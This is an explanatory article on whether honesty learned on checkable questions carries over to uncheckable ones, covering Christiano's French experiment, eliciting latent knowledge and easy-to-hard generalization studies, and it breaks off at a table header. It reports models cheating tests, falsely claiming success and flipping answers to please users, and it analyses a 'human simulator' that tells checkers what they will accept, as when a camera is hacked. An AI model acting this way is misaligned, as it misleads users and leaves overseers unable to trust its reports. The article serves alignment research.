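# Measuring whether honesty trained on checkable tasks carries over to tasks nobody can check

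## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by rewarding good answers. They can reward an honest answer only if they can recognize one. They usually can when the question is about arithmetic, computer code or facts in reference works, but often can't when the answer is a long-range forecast, a new scientific argument or a verdict on whether another AI system is safe. Those may be the questions on which people most want a model's help. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), asked whether training that makes a model honest wherever people can check its answers also makes it honest where they can't. He thought researchers could learn a lot about this by experimenting on the models they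 already had.

The question has since become more practical. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. He sees this mostly on larger and harder tasks, and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. This is his impression from using the systems, but a related behaviour has been measured. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites two figures from developers' own documents. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Testers could count these cases because they knew beforehand that the tasks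 had no honest solution.

### How developers train a model

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and gives the model a broad stock of information but not the habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both name George W. Bush. The model fresh from pretraining then goes on to governors, executive orders and the numbering of calendar years, while the model with further training gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

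*Fine-tuning* is this further training, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely and the penalized ones less likely. The reward can come from a mechanical check, such as running code or comparing a result with the known solution. Such a check works for a *verifiable task*, one whose result someone can check reliably. Checking often depends on *ground truth*, the correct answer to a question, known independently of the model under test.

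For everything else, developers mostly fall back on human opinion. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores far more answers than people could read. Lambert describes the resulting signal as "at best a proxy objective". The model being trained can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. If the people making the comparisons prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns that preference too.

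*Held-out data* are examples that developers keep out of training so they can test the model on material it has not seen. These examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so they show only how the model handles similar material. A *distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the training examples and those the model meets later, as when a model trained on news articles has to deal with text messages. Researchers can create such a shift by withholding a whole kind of task, a *held-out domain*, from training. They would be looking for what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learns a goal that fits all of its training data but is wrong on new data.

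### Christiano's French experiment

Christiano's example starts with a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, pretrained on plenty of English and French but no large set of translations. The model predicts French well, so it must have learned a good deal about what French sentences mean. It can also write English. Developers want it to answer English questions about French sentences, such as why a certain verb form would be a mistake, what a word means, or whether the speaker sounds angry or sad.

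Suppose the developers read no French. With a textbook they can check answers about grammar, and with a dictionary they can check answers about the meanings of words. For tone they have nothing comparable. So they fine-tune the model on grammar and definitions, and then ask it about tone. Christiano lays the situation out as a grid, an idea he credits to a talk by the AI researcher John Schulman:

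| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model answers questions about it accurately | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick means training has directly selected for that use of that knowledge. The ticks in the top row come from pretraining, and the two in the bottom row come from fine-tuning. The question mark stands for what the model does about tone once training has fixed the other five cells.

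For French, researchers can find out because bilingual speakers know the answers. During training, the bilinguals supply or grade answers about grammar and definitions, but not about tone. Afterwards, they grade the model's answers about tone. The developers in the story represent people facing a question they can't answer themselves.

The real problem looks more like an earlier version of the example. In *unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), Christiano used Klingon instead of French and supposed that nobody spoke both languages. If the model offers two explanations of "qapla", one saying it means a great success and the other a minor one, a rater who reads only English has no basis for preferring either. Christiano argued that hiring better-informed raters would not help for long, since models will eventually acquire knowledge that no human has.

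Christiano recommends comparing two models on the same domain, one whose training included that domain and one whose training left it out. Otherwise, a lower score on tone than on grammar might only mean that tone is harder, not that honesty failed to carry over. The columns can also be levels of difficulty or kinds of text. Researchers could train on school-level sentences and test on college-level ones, or train on fiction and news and test on informal conversation. Machine learning usually generalizes better from many varied examples, but Christiano wants only about three to five columns because the situation he cares about also has few. Its columns are questions people answer quickly, questions that take careful thought, questions on which careful people slip but a thorough analysis catches the mistake, and questions people never get right, so a developer has only a handful of jumps between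 columns to learn from.

Christiano guessed that the plain version would fail. He had more hope for a version that also rewards plausibility. Someone who knows no French can still reject an answer that merely translates a word when the question was about tone. Training against such answers should leave two kinds of model: an *honest reporter*, which gives the answer it represents as true on both checked and unchecked questions, and a *human simulator*, which gives the answer its human checker would accept as true. Since training has already forced the model to answer truthfully about grammar and definitions, answering truthfully about everything might be easiest for it to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%.

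He also acknowledged a weakness in the example. Ordinary text contains many honest explanations of French, so a model might do well on tone by imitating them, but no such explanations exist for things nobody knows. He suggested that a game would make a cleaner test. For instance, a model pretrained without any text about StarCraft could play the game and explain its play.

### Honesty is not accuracy

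The bottom row of the grid records accurate answers, but the question is about honesty. *Accuracy* is being right. *Honesty*, for a model, is reporting what the model itself represents as true, including how uncertain it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of each without the other. In one, George mistakenly believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and tells Hillary so. In the other, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta thinks his comrade is hiding with cousins but tells his interrogators, to mislead them, that the man is in the cemetery. The man happens to be there, so an examiner with an answer key would mark Ibbieta's dishonest answer right and George's honest one wrong.

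Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built this distinction into a test of language models. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and take a consistent answer as its belief. They also put the same fact into a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. They measure honesty by comparing the model's response to that prompt with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with ground truth. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record no belief and so don't count the response as a lie.

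Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly, and −1 that one reverses the other.) The models date from early 2025 or before, and a correlation across models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of size. Ren and colleagues say developers often read a higher accuracy score as a sign of greater honesty, and the results are still enough to rule out that inference.

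### Why the model must already have the knowledge

Suppose the French model, trained on grammar and definitions, describes an angry sentence as cheerful. It may never have learned how anger sounds in French, in which case the error comes from ignorance, like George's. Or it may have learned this, but training on the other two subjects did not lead it to report what it had learned. Only the second case is a failure of honesty to carry over, but the bilingual graders see the same wrong answer in both.

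The top row of the grid serves this purpose. If the model's predictions for the rest of a letter change in the right way when the opening turns from sad to angry, the model has registered the tone, regardless of how it answers when asked. Christiano wanted to hold the capability fixed in this way, so that researchers could attribute a bad result to the model's reporting rather than to its French. The comparison model, which was trained on tone, also helps. If it answers well after only a little training, the knowledge was probably there already. More training weakens this inference, because it may have taught the model to recognize tone as well as to describe it.

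Asking the model directly, as Ren and colleagues do, is a weaker guide on this point. Their method catches a model that says one thing without pressure and another under pressure. A human simulator would give the same acceptable falsehood every time, so the test would record it as a belief. Without other evidence, the concept of honesty also becomes unclear. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. An experiment on honesty therefore needs a domain where researchers can show that the model has the knowledge without relying on its answers.

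### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

"Questions people can't check" covers quite different things, and Bowkis and colleagues offer useful terms for them. A *crisp* task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses very well, so their judgements make a good training signal. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. The paper's examples come largely from research, such as deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether a more advanced model is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective.

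The word "systematically" matters because developers can average out graders' random mistakes by collecting more grades, but not mistakes the graders share. With more grades, training only rewards a shared mistake more consistently. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and a model trained on their approval would have learned to defend it.

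Whether a task can be supervised also depends on the supervisor. Judging the tone of a French sentence is a fuzzy task that is easy for a bilingual speaker but impossible for someone who speaks only English. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using such tasks, easy for an expert and hard for a non-expert, as stand-ins for tasks that are hard for everyone. They also suggest finished research problems whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. In both cases, somebody knows the ground truth and can withhold it until the end of the experiment. An *unsupervisable domain*, by contrast, is a set of tasks on which no available person or procedure can reliably tell good answers from bad ones, so nobody can directly measure whether honesty has carried over to it. Extending a result from a stand-in to such a domain is a further inference that needs its own argument.

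### The kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence is theoretical and concerns which kinds of model would pass the same training. Much of the rest comes from experiments in which researchers have the correct answers but withhold them until evaluation. In studies of *easy-to-hard generalization*, researchers train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones. In studies of *weak-to-strong generalization*, a strong model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker one. In *sandwiching*, non-experts supervise a model with more knowledge than they have, and experts grade the result. Other researchers withhold a whole domain from training, much as Christiano proposed, or train models to admit errors and hidden aims in some settings and test whether they also do so in others. Another approach uses a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a property such as truth from the model's internal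 activations instead of relying on its answers.

Other methods also work without an answer key, for example by checking whether a model's answers agree with one another. One family of these, called unsupervised elicitation, tries to draw out what a model knows without giving it correct answers to learn from. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) treats it alongside easy-to-hard generalization, since both aim to steer models on tasks that humans can't supervise.

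## Why good answers on checked questions do not settle the unchecked ones

Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes a strategy in which developers choose questions that people can answer reliably and train a model on those answers. In his example, a system trained this way also makes money for its owner. It buys a stock because it has inferred from a month of talks between executives that a merger is coming. The owner would want to know about the talks. But the training questions covered only things the owner could know, so a system that answered all of them correctly might or might not mention the talks.

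### Two policies with the same score

A *policy* is the rule by which a model turns a question into an answer. Christiano's *intended policy*, which an honest reporter follows, translates the model's own picture of the world into words. His *instrumental policy* gives whatever answer earns the reward, so it gives true answers only as long as they earn it. When the reward depends on matching human answers, this policy predicts what a person would say, as a human simulator does. Christiano writes in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* that a model could acquire the instrumental policy without long-term planning or an understanding of how its training works.

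*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, addresses the same problem. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, since it affects the footage, while a person watching the footage sees nothing wrong. *Latent knowledge* is information like this, which a model uses but people can't see. The report's goal is to elicit it only for "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model's latent knowledge includes it.

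A later write-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), uses the example of a camera pointed at a diamond on a pedestal. The table below includes its two cases, the intact diamond and the hacked camera, and adds two more. In each case, someone asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happened | What the checker sees | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Reward |
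|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Full for both |
| A thief took it in view of the camera | An empty pedestal | No | No | Full for both |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | The diamond | No | Yes | Only for the simulator |
| A thief took it while the camera was off | Nothing | No | Nobody can tell | None, as nobody can grade it |

Developers can leave cases with a switched-off camera out of training because they know they can't tell whether the diamond is there. They can't deliberately exclude cases with a hacked camera, because the footage looks just like footage of an intact diamond. If they are lucky, the training data contain no hacked-camera cases, and the two policies give the same answers throughout training.

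Let *m(q)* be the answer the model represents as true for a question *q*, and *c(q)* the answer the checker accepts. The honest reporter outputs *m(q)* and the human simulator outputs *c(q)*. The reward is 1 if the output equals *c(q)* and 0 otherwise. If *m(q)* = *c(q)* for every training question, both policies receive the maximum reward, and adding more such questions would not distinguish them. Their rewards differ only on questions where *m(q)* ≠ *c(q)*.

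*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay about the ELK report, concludes that a model trained on flawless labels has "no reason to prefer either" the truth or what the questioner believes is true. Both earn the same reward in training, but training procedures find some policies more readily than others, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn.

### What could favour either policy

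The usual argument for expecting honesty is that it is simple. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, in the comments on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, says that answering as well as you can feels like a much simpler way to be correct than predicting what a human would say. On this view, a model that has learned to translate its picture of the world into English can use the same translation for every question, checked or not.

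Christiano thinks simplicity could just as well favour the simulator. A model that represents the world in detail also represents people in detail, especially if its work involves predicting them. It can reuse its representation of people to predict what a checker would say, but it may need new machinery to translate its own representations into words. He once illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose the model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. A rule that picks out the checker's answers within that picture might take another 1,000 bits, while rules for translating the picture into English might take 10,000. The difference is tiny next to a trillion, but a learning process that always selected the shorter description would still end up with the simulator.

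Errors in the labels also favour the simulator. If a checker gets 2 of 100 training questions wrong, and the model knows the right answers, an honest reporter scores 98 and a perfect simulator scores 100. This advantage requires predictable errors, since a model can't learn to reproduce random slips. Even true labels can have a similar effect. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that a model rewarded for matching the human's wording has to learn how the human thinks. Christiano agreed that this needed a fix and suggested penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another.

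More careful labelling would not remove the simulator, because a checker can reason perfectly and still lack information. Christiano's follow-up, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), describes an idealized human checker with a formula:

HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = *ω*))

Here *s* is a possible history of the world, O(*s*) is what the human would observe if *s* were real, and *ω* is what the human did observe. The human calculates the probability of each history given *ω* and uses those probabilities to answer the question. If the camera has been hacked, *ω* is footage of a diamond, and the human assigns nearly all the probability to histories in which the diamond is safe. The human has reasoned correctly, but a model that has learned this formula exactly will still report that the diamond is there, even if it is gone. *ARC's first technical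 report* (2021), the center's announcement of the report, therefore identifies the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Pretraining could help a model learn either to answer honestly or to predict the checker's answer. Ordinary text contains honest explanations of French, which favour honesty, at least in Christiano's translation test. But a language model is first trained to predict what people write, so predicting a checker's answer is close to what it already does.

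Most of this is argument rather than experimental evidence. The bit counts are illustrations, and Christiano did not measure how complex either policy would be in a real network. A simulator outscores an honest reporter on mislabelled questions by simple arithmetic, but only experiments can show how much this difference affects real training. Weak-to-strong studies are relevant because their training labels contain known mistakes. Researchers could also test the effect of pretraining by leaving a subject out of the pretraining text, as Christiano proposed for StarCraft.

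Current models also sometimes say things they have the information to contradict. In 2026, Anthropic described 12 settings with conflicting pressures in which models flipped their answers to please the user, invented reasoning and contradicted facts they stated correctly when asked neutrally. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that models learn to exploit a training signal that is only a proxy for what developers want. So there is good reason to take the instrumental policy seriously, but a test that looks for contradictions can't detect a consistent human simulator.

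### Extra rules that might single out honesty

An additional rule in training might separate the two policies if the reward can't. The Alignment Research Center held a contest for such rules in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each family.

One family of proposals uses the hacked camera case, where an honest reporter answers differently depending on whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe, and a simulator doesn't. Developers could therefore reward models whose answers vary more with their internal state. The center's counterexample is a model that uses its internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit what people can see, then describes that world, so its answers vary a lot without tracking the truth.

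Another proposal is to penalize a model whose answers jump when its internal state has barely changed. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. A simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth, while an honest reporter's answer barely changes between the ninth and the tenth. The penalty fails if the model stores its picture of the world as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence changes the internal state only slightly but may describe a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

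These counterexamples describe models that could exist, and the center does not estimate how likely training is to produce them. They show that the proposed rules don't guarantee an honest reporter. A developer who only wanted to make an honest reporter more likely might still find some of the rules useful.

### Rewarding plausible and consistent answers

Christiano's remedy in the French experiment was to reward plausible answers about tone while still training the model on correct answers about grammar and definitions. Asked whether an author is angry or sad, the model might reply that *en colère* means "angry". The developers can reject that reply because it doesn't answer the question. If the model replies that the word *fin* suggests the author is more likely sad than angry, they accept the answer, although they can't tell whether it is correct. In Christiano's grid, this adds a row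 for plausible answers, with a tick under all three subjects, and accuracy about tone remains the only unknown.

The developers can then make the checks stricter. They can look up the literal meaning of the sentence and penalize the model if the tone it claims fits that meaning badly. They can also ask about the same French construction in several contexts and see whether the descriptions agree. Each check removes some careless models. Those that remain either tell the truth about tone or make things up very convincingly, and Christiano hoped that telling the truth would be easier to learn.

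In the discussion under the post, he gave these checks another purpose. A model may have registered tone without understanding what an English speaker means by a question about it. Training it to give plausible answers shows it what sort of statement people are looking for. Without that training, a bad result might only mean that the model misunderstood the question.

### The dispute over coherent but inaccurate models

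Christiano gave a strong positive result a 50% chance. Jonathan Uesato, a machine-learning researcher who commented at length, put the chance of a negative result above 80%, though he called this a very rough number. He expected the model to do well enough on tone to impress many people, but also to give more answers that sound right but are wrong than a model trained directly on tone would. He thought it would be irresponsible to rely on such a model for important decisions affecting society.

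The two estimates rested on similar standards of success. Another commenter imagined that a model trained on correct answers about tone gave coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, while a model trained only for coherence did so 17% of the time. Christiano said he would tentatively count that as a negative result. For a method meant to work however capable models become, he wanted answers that reflect everything the system knows.

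Christiano and Uesato disagreed about which policies would pass the checks. Christiano pictured every possible question-answering policy as a point in an enormous space. He thought training was unlikely to find the honest policy directly, but the checks would rule out most of the others and perhaps leave only a few isolated points. He admitted that the literal picture was too optimistic. Uesato thought a continuous range of policies would remain, from completely honest ones to ones that are coherent but often wrong. Training for plausibility would then make the answers somewhat more accurate but the remaining errors much harder to spot, which might hide the problem.

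Christiano asked in reply what a coherent but often inaccurate model would be. He argued that a model has to do a lot of work to stay consistent under questioning, and that this work requires understanding what the terms mean to people. Developers could also keep adding checks until the answers looked coherent however a person investigated them, and at that point he thought honesty would be much more plausible. Uesato compared this to *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them, and doubted that it would ever remove every failure.

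The random-seed model from the 2022 contest is a fair answer to Christiano's question. In the French case, the model would recognize that a letter is angry, pick wistfulness as another mood that fits the words, and answer every question as if the letter were wistful. No check by an English speaker would catch it. This supports Uesato's claim that such policies exist, but it doesn't settle whether training would produce one before it produced an honest policy. The Alignment Research Center thinks the random-seed model is easier to learn only when simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating directly.

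They also argued about how much a passed check proves. Uesato said that an answer that fails a check is bad, but one that passes may be bad too. Christiano replied that a pass can show that an answer is good when the smaller answers fully determine the larger one. For instance, the lines of an invoice determine its total, so if the lines are right and the total agrees with them, the total is right. Uesato accepted this but thought the condition rarely holds. It doesn't seem to hold for tone, since a sentence with the same grammar and dictionary meanings can be sincere or sarcastic.

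Uesato pointed to earlier projects, such as work on summarizing text, in which models had learned to satisfy careless raters. He took these to show the result of rewarding plausibility alone, which he gave less than a 1% chance of producing honest answers without help from the checked subjects. Christiano did not think anyone had run the relevant experiment, because careless raters are also careless about coherence, and nobody in those projects had asked several questions about one text and compared the answers. Uesato conceded that nobody had "really tried", so neither estimate rested on a direct test, though he still counted the many half-attempts as evidence against the idea.

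### Optimism about generalization and optimism about oversight

Uesato distinguished two reasons to expect people to get trustworthy help on questions they can't check. *Optimism about generalization* is the belief that feedback on easier questions will train a model to behave well on harder ones too. *Optimism about scalable oversight* is the belief that AI can help people check more, until they can check all or nearly all important questions. For example, models could summarize the arguments on each side of a hard question, break it into smaller questions or propose scientific ideas that people can evaluate. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, makes the same distinction in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He bases the hope for oversight on the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that AI assistance makes evaluation easier still.

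A negative result in the French experiment would count against optimism about generalization. It would provide little evidence about oversight, because the experiment deliberately gives the developers no help in judging tone. Uesato made this point and Christiano agreed, but they differed on how many people's views the result would affect. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano's impression was that a large fraction of the optimists were counting on sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly. Uesato more often met people who were counting on careful oversight, but said he might have been reading his own view into theirs.

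Christiano was sceptical of the argument that the models tested were too weak and that stronger ones will do better. The model in the experiment already has the knowledge, and he saw no reason to expect greater intelligence alone to make it report what it knows. He also did not expect models like GPT-3 to follow the instrumental policy yet. If they failed, the cause would probably be something more mundane that researchers could study straight away. If they succeeded, he would conclude that the instrumental policy was the main remaining reason for pessimism. Even a strong positive result from a model of that generation would therefore not have ruled out human simulators among its successors.

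Christiano did not think oversight would be enough indefinitely, and he wanted to combine it with generalization. Developers would rely on generalization where they had reason to expect it, such as on factual questions about the present, and use the answers to help supervise harder judgements. A negative result would then hurt oversight too, because supervisors would be working from reports they had no reason to trust.

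## Experiments that train on easy questions and test on hard ones

Questions that people can't check are often harder than the ones they can, and difficulty is simple to vary in an experiment. Researchers take a dataset with known answers, sort the questions by difficulty, train a model on the easy ones and test it on the hard ones.

The score on hard questions means little without two comparisons. Testing the model with no extra training shows what it could already do. Training a second copy on hard questions shows how much it could have gained from labels that nobody could supply in practice. If the copy trained on easy questions does almost as well as the copy trained on hard ones, labels for the hard questions would have added little.

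### How much of the gain easy training delivers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reduced this comparison to one number, the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

Each term is accuracy on the hard test questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on none. Suppose the untrained model gets 55% right, the easy-trained copy 59% and the hard-trained copy 60%. Then SGR is 4/5, or 80%, although the untrained and hard-trained scores are only five points apart. Scores of 5%, 45% and 55% would also give 80%, but easy training would then have added forty points instead of four. A small gap also makes SGR more sensitive to error. If the easy-trained score is off by one point, SGR moves by twenty points in the first case and two in the second.

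Hase and colleagues used four datasets. ARC contains American school science questions from third to eighth grade, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems. StrategyQA asks yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts. They also used high-school and college questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They measured difficulty in seven ways, though no dataset had annotations for all seven. Six were human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how hard the question was for smaller language models.

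The models tested had 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and came mainly from Meta's Llama-2 family. The main experiments "trained" a model only by putting eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. Others used 160 examples to fine-tune the model or to fit a small classifier to its internal activations.

SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On ARC, it was at least 96% whichever human measure separated the easy questions from the hard ones. It was 97% on MMLU, with high-school questions as the easy set and college questions as the hard set, 79% on GSM8K, and 72% on StrategyQA. On MMLU, it stayed near 100% for all three sizes of Llama-2.

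Some of these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 59 percentage points for the MMLU estimate and plus or minus 93 for StrategyQA, which is wide enough to include no transfer at all. Only some of the ARC estimates are precise, such as 96% plus or minus 10 for school grade. One reason for the wide intervals is that supervision of any kind added little on most of the datasets. With examples drawn from the whole MMLU selection, accuracy on that selection rose only from 48.3% to 56.8%, so the ratio divides one small difference by another.

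The exception was GSM8K, where eight examples raised accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%. Eight examples can't have taught the model arithmetic, so most of that gain must have come from showing it how to set out its working and give an answer. Hase and colleagues did check whether the format of the examples explained their results on MMLU and StrategyQA. They tried prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format and found that accuracy on hard questions still depended on how difficult the examples were. They concluded that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. As one possible mechanism, they suggest that the examples encourage the model to answer from an internal representation of truth, which would be the same for easy and hard questions. A model that did this would be close to an honest reporter, but they did not test for such a representation.

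They also tried a wider gap in difficulty, training models on ARC questions and testing them on the college questions in MMLU. SGR was 74% with eighth-grade training examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

Easy data had a further advantage when the hard labels contained mistakes. Hase and colleagues corrupted the MMLU training labels so that hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data did. Such a gap in error rates is plausible for difficult subjects, where even experts make many mistakes. A developer might therefore do better with a small set of accurately labelled easy questions than with an expert's best guesses about hard ones.

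### Writing solutions and judging them

Leike's case for oversight assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. If so, a model trained to judge solutions to easy problems might remain useful on hard problems even when a model trained to write such solutions does not. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. They counted levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard.

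Their writers learned from worked solutions written by GPT-4 or ChatGPT instead of humans. The larger writer, with 34 billion parameters, solved 35.4% of a 500-problem test set after training on the better-quality solutions at all levels, and 32.2% after training on the easy levels alone. The test set covers all five levels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the hard problems.

The judges were reward models trained to score the correctness of each step of a solution, the final answer, or both. Sun and colleagues had a writer produce many solutions to each problem, then took a vote among the final answers, weighting each solution's vote by the judge's score. This beat an unweighted vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems, even though the judge had been trained only on easy ones. The researchers concluded that judges transfer to hard problems better than writers do. But a judge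 can only pick out a correct solution if the writer has produced one, so the weighted vote makes better use of an ability the writer already has.

They then used the judges as a source of reward in reinforcement learning. Their best model with 7 billion parameters reached 34.0% on the test set with human supervision on easy problems only, against 33.0% for the previous best model trained on all levels. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning was on easy problems, where the model's score rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. A little over half of the test problems are hard, so that is about three more solutions.

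A version fine-tuned on every level solved 13.7% of the hard problems, slightly fewer than the version fine-tuned only on easy levels. A recovered share means little with results like these, and Sun and colleagues decided not to report SGR or performance gap recovered (PGR), a similar measure used in weak-to-strong experiments.

The method also worked on programming. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter writer and judge on introductory problems, then had the judge choose among 16 attempts at harder ones. The share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 6.0% with the writer's single best guess to 10.7% with the judge's choice. At competition level, it rose from 1% to 3%.

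Later work supports transfer from grade-school mathematics to harder mathematics, but gives less reason for confidence about the hardest problems. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), judges that wrote out their reasoning were trained only on grade-school mathematics, yet they improved the selection of solutions to high-school competition problems. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on leading models' solutions to Olympiad problems from 2024 onwards. One judge scored 37.3 out of 100 at finding the first error, compared with 78.3 on an earlier benchmark. The weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. Rewards from such a judge would not train a model to avoid mistakes the judge misses.

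### Difficulty measured on models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They suspected that human ideas of difficulty had made the earlier results less clear, so they ranked questions by how well language models had performed on them. They used public leaderboard results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six datasets, including ARC, GSM8K, MATH and a harder version of MMLU.

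To turn these results into a scale they used *item response theory*, which examiners developed to compare students and test questions. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each question *i* has a difficulty *βᵢ* and each test-taker *j* has an ability *θⱼ*. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θⱼ* − *βᵢ*)))

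If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 88% if ability is two units higher and falls to 12% if ability is two units lower. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers, so a question rates as hard when even models that do well on other questions get it wrong.

More elaborate versions add parameters for guessing or for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Kordi and colleagues tried several and found that the extra parameters could distort the ranking. One version put questions no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale. The simple version gave almost the same order when fitted to a random quarter of the models. It also predicted which questions would be hard for newer models not used in the ranking.

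The researchers divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested each on the other nine. The models did best on bins close to the one they had trained on. The gain shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below what it had been before fine-tuning. On the harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but got worse from about the middle of the scale onward. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was also poor. On a set of varied reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest bin became worse at easy questions.

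The results varied a good deal between datasets. On GSM8K, Alibaba's Qwen models showed moderate transfer, but the Llama models showed hardly any. On ARC, almost nothing changed, whichever bin the models had trained on.

The ranking may be the most useful result. Model difficulty correlated only weakly with human difficulty. Most correlations were below 0.3, and the highest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest bin, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. A college question about classifying a newly found enzyme was in the easiest bin.

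Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found much the same using difficulty measured on real students. They used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for 21 language models. The correlation between these estimates and student difficulty ranged from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

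Human and model difficulty match more closely in some settings. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares people and small models on deliberately confusing computer code. For models trained to reason step by step, the correlation with human accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47, and for the others it was near zero. Models may also represent how hard problems are for humans, even when different problems are hard for the models. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, estimated difficulty from models' internal activations. Their estimates had a correlation of up to 0.88 with human difficulty on competition mathematics, but at most 0.58 with model difficulty on GSM8K. Some of that gap may be due to the datasets, which were different for the two kinds of rating.

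### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

| | Difficulty | Training | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
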